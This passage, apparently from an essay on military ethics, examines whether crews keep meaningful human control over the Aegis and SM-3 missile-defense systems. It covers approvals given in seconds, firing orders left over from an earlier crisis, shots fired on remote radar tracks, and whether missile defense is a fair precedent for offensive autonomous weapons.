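Trabucco raises a more basic objection. She treats assigning responsibility as separate from control because it happens after the attack and doesn't change what the weapon does. This is true of the blame itself, but expecting blame can influence a captain before the shot. A captain who expects to answer for a rule has good reason to test it and to ask who last checked the intelligence behind it, though acting on that reason takes time and information.

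Investigators also need records. Deveraux proposes mandatory reports of mistaken engagements and a shared database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a proposal that countries keep a record of every engagement for an international body to inspect. For investigators to judge a decision made in advance, the record would have to start well before the engagement. It should show who approved the rule, what intelligence they relied on, and who last confirmed that the rule still applied.

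### A crew that approves everything

Suppose the crew must approve every SM-3 shot, and during a raid a sailor approves each recommendation within two seconds. These launches are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but that doesn't establish that the sailor controls them.

Decision speed alone doesn't determine whether human control is meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot to be in control even with only seconds to fire at an aircraft seen solely on radar, because the pilot combines the radar data with other knowledge to judge the shot. A sailor who has followed the raid for several minutes may be able to do the same in two seconds.

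The earlier formula for the value of a human check can be used to test whether control is meaningful. A sailor's approval carries information only when c, the chance of stopping a wrong shot, is greater than w, the chance of stopping a right one. A sailor who approves everything has a c and a w of zero, like the person who presses a button when the light comes on. A sailor who refuses one shot in twenty at random has a c and a w of 0.05, so their approval carries no information either.

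*Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) describes something similar aboard USS Vincennes. The cruiser and another ship were tracking the Iranian airliner under different numbers, and when the system merged the tracks it kept the other ship's number. It then gave the Vincennes's old number, 4474, to an aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the contact approaching the ship, at least one sailor apparently typed in the number and read out the descending aircraft's data.

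Hew compares this with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of a man who answers questions in Chinese by using a rulebook to match symbols he doesn't understand. Hew argues that a commander whose system leads them to handle symbols this way is no longer acting as a moral agent, and so can't fairly be praised or blamed for the result. He knows of no established procedure for dividing the responsibility among other people.

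Aegis may still be under human control during a raid if officers wrote a careful firing rule in advance and tested it. But the officers exercise that control, and a sailor's approval during the raid adds nothing to it. The Navy might do better to let Aegis fire automatically under the rule and have the sailor watch for tracks that look odd.

### An order left over from another crisis

Suppose the captain activates the rule during a week of attacks from K. A truce follows, but the rule is still in effect a month later, when the government that controls K announces a satellite launch.

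If a person must approve each shot, the captain can read the announcement and hold fire. If the computer fires by itself, Wood's reasoning implies that the captain still had control but used it negligently, because the limits no longer fit the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini set a stricter standard, under which a machine may attack a target that people chose beforehand only if a person confirms that nothing has since changed that might make the attack unlawful. The officers used good judgment when they wrote the rule, but the war has since ended and nobody made that check.

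An old order can also be too narrow. If the enemy moves its launchers outside the area the order names, a captain may have no authority to protect a port from them. Japanese captains could face this problem under an order limited to missiles falling on Japan. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, distinguishes following rules from exercising judgment, and warns that restraint can be "ethically costly" when it allows avoidable harm. A captain who holds fire because the order doesn't mention the new launch site has obeyed it but may still have made the wrong choice.

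An expiry date on advance authority helps only partly, because an order that lapses too soon leaves a gap in authority, and renewing one every few months can become routine. Commanders could also make the order lapse when certain events occur, such as a truce, an announced space launch or the ship's move to another region. A named officer would then have to decide whether to issue it again.

### A shot the crew can't check

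In an engage-on-remote shot, the captain may fire at a missile that the ship's own radar never detects. Hew argues that a commander who works from symbols on a screen must be able to confirm that the sensors are working and that their operators are using them properly. On his account, a captain who can't check a distant radar can't be a full moral agent in that decision, however long the captain thinks about it.

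Horowitz and Scharre are more lenient. They accept that a pilot may bomb a target that other people selected, because those people remain responsible for selecting it. But they say that relying on others must not become "blind trust". Trust and blind trust are hard to tell apart in the combat information center, because a plausible but false track looks the same as a good one.

Without good evidence that a remote radar's track is accurate, the captain controls whether the ship launches an interceptor but has little control over what it attacks. Aegis requests an estimate of the track's likely errors, which helps but may not reveal a misaligned radar. The radar's crew could provide better evidence by tracking a satellite with a known orbit and sending the ship the date of the check and the size of the error. A second sensor would be better still, if it didn't share the first one's faults.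 With such evidence, the captain has reasons to trust the track, and a named person ashore is responsible for the radar.

Bode and Watts's conditions would be harder to meet. The captain may understand the situation well from intelligence and the missile's predicted path, but has few ways to question the track itself. More time wouldn't help unless another sensor reported in the meantime.

### Aegis as a precedent

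People who defend new autonomous weapons often point out that navies have accepted automatic fire for decades. Deveraux treats this history as a precedent and expects analysts to extend the argument about speed to offensive weapons as the pace of fighting increases. Wood instead uses existing systems to argue that requiring direct human control over every individual attack is too strict, because it would rule out many missile defenses that almost nobody objects to.

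Wood's argument counts against a rigid rule, but it doesn't justify a looser rule for every weapon. Governments could make an exception for defensive systems, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, and keep a strict standard for other weapons.

Bode and Watts question whether existing practice should count as a precedent. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems, and over the years their habits have created an unspoken norm that a minor role for the operator is appropriate, which nobody openly debated before it took hold. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, similarly argues that weapons already in use have shaped how states think about human control. Long use shows that governments tolerate a practice, but it is weak evidence that the practice is sound, given the accidents with Aegis and Patriot.

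Scharre accepts Aegis under human supervision but denies that it is a precedent for weapons that search for targets on their own. In the interview, he said that a true comparison would mean switching the ship to full Auto-Special, pointing it at enemy territory "and having everybody get off the ship". The software might be identical, but nobody would be there to stop it after a mistake.

Whether the British military accepted autonomy in a weapon depended on the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that an early version of the Brimstone missile, which could operate only by finding its own targets, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

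Ballistic missile defense has four features that make advance authority easier to accept. The table compares it with automatic fire at aircraft, Deveraux's hypothetical screen of small drones protecting ground forces, and a munition that searches for vehicles.

| Feature | SM-3 against ballistic missiles | Aegis against aircraft | Protective drone screen | Munition hunting vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
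| Few harmless objects fit the description | Yes, apart from space launches and tests | No | Depends on nearby friendly and civilian drones | Depends on the place |
| Nobody is aboard the target | Almost always | No | Only if it attacks drones alone | Usually not |
| The purpose is defensive | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually not |
| The target's path identifies it | Yes, once its engine stops | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |

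A narrow target class lets the officer who writes the rule foresee what the weapon will hit. If nobody is aboard the target, a mistake is less likely to kill. When the purpose is defensive, the weapon fires only in response to an attack, and people may die if it doesn't fire. A recognizable path lets the computer identify the target from its motion, which an enemy can't easily disguise and civilian traffic doesn't share.

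Acceptance of missile defense could help justify another weapon only if all four conditions held for that weapon and people were still on watch. A weapon that fails one of the conditions might be acceptable for other reasons, but its supporters would have to give those reasons. Deveraux's drone screen soon stops resembling missile defense. He concedes that it may struggle to tell friend from foe, and he would let a commander give up supervision when the unit is in danger of being overrun.

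The contrast is greater for offensive weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. These weapons circle an area before striking. A person may have picked the target earlier, which would make them more like an ordinary homing missile. If nobody did, the example of ballistic missile defense does not justify using them.

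The precedent doesn't cover everything an Aegis ship does. Auto-Special is best documented for use against aircraft and cruise missiles, where people may be aboard the target or an airliner may be nearby. The case for automatic fire is stronger with SM-3, but it could weaken as missiles change, because a captain would know less about how a rule written in advance would work against maneuvering warheads.
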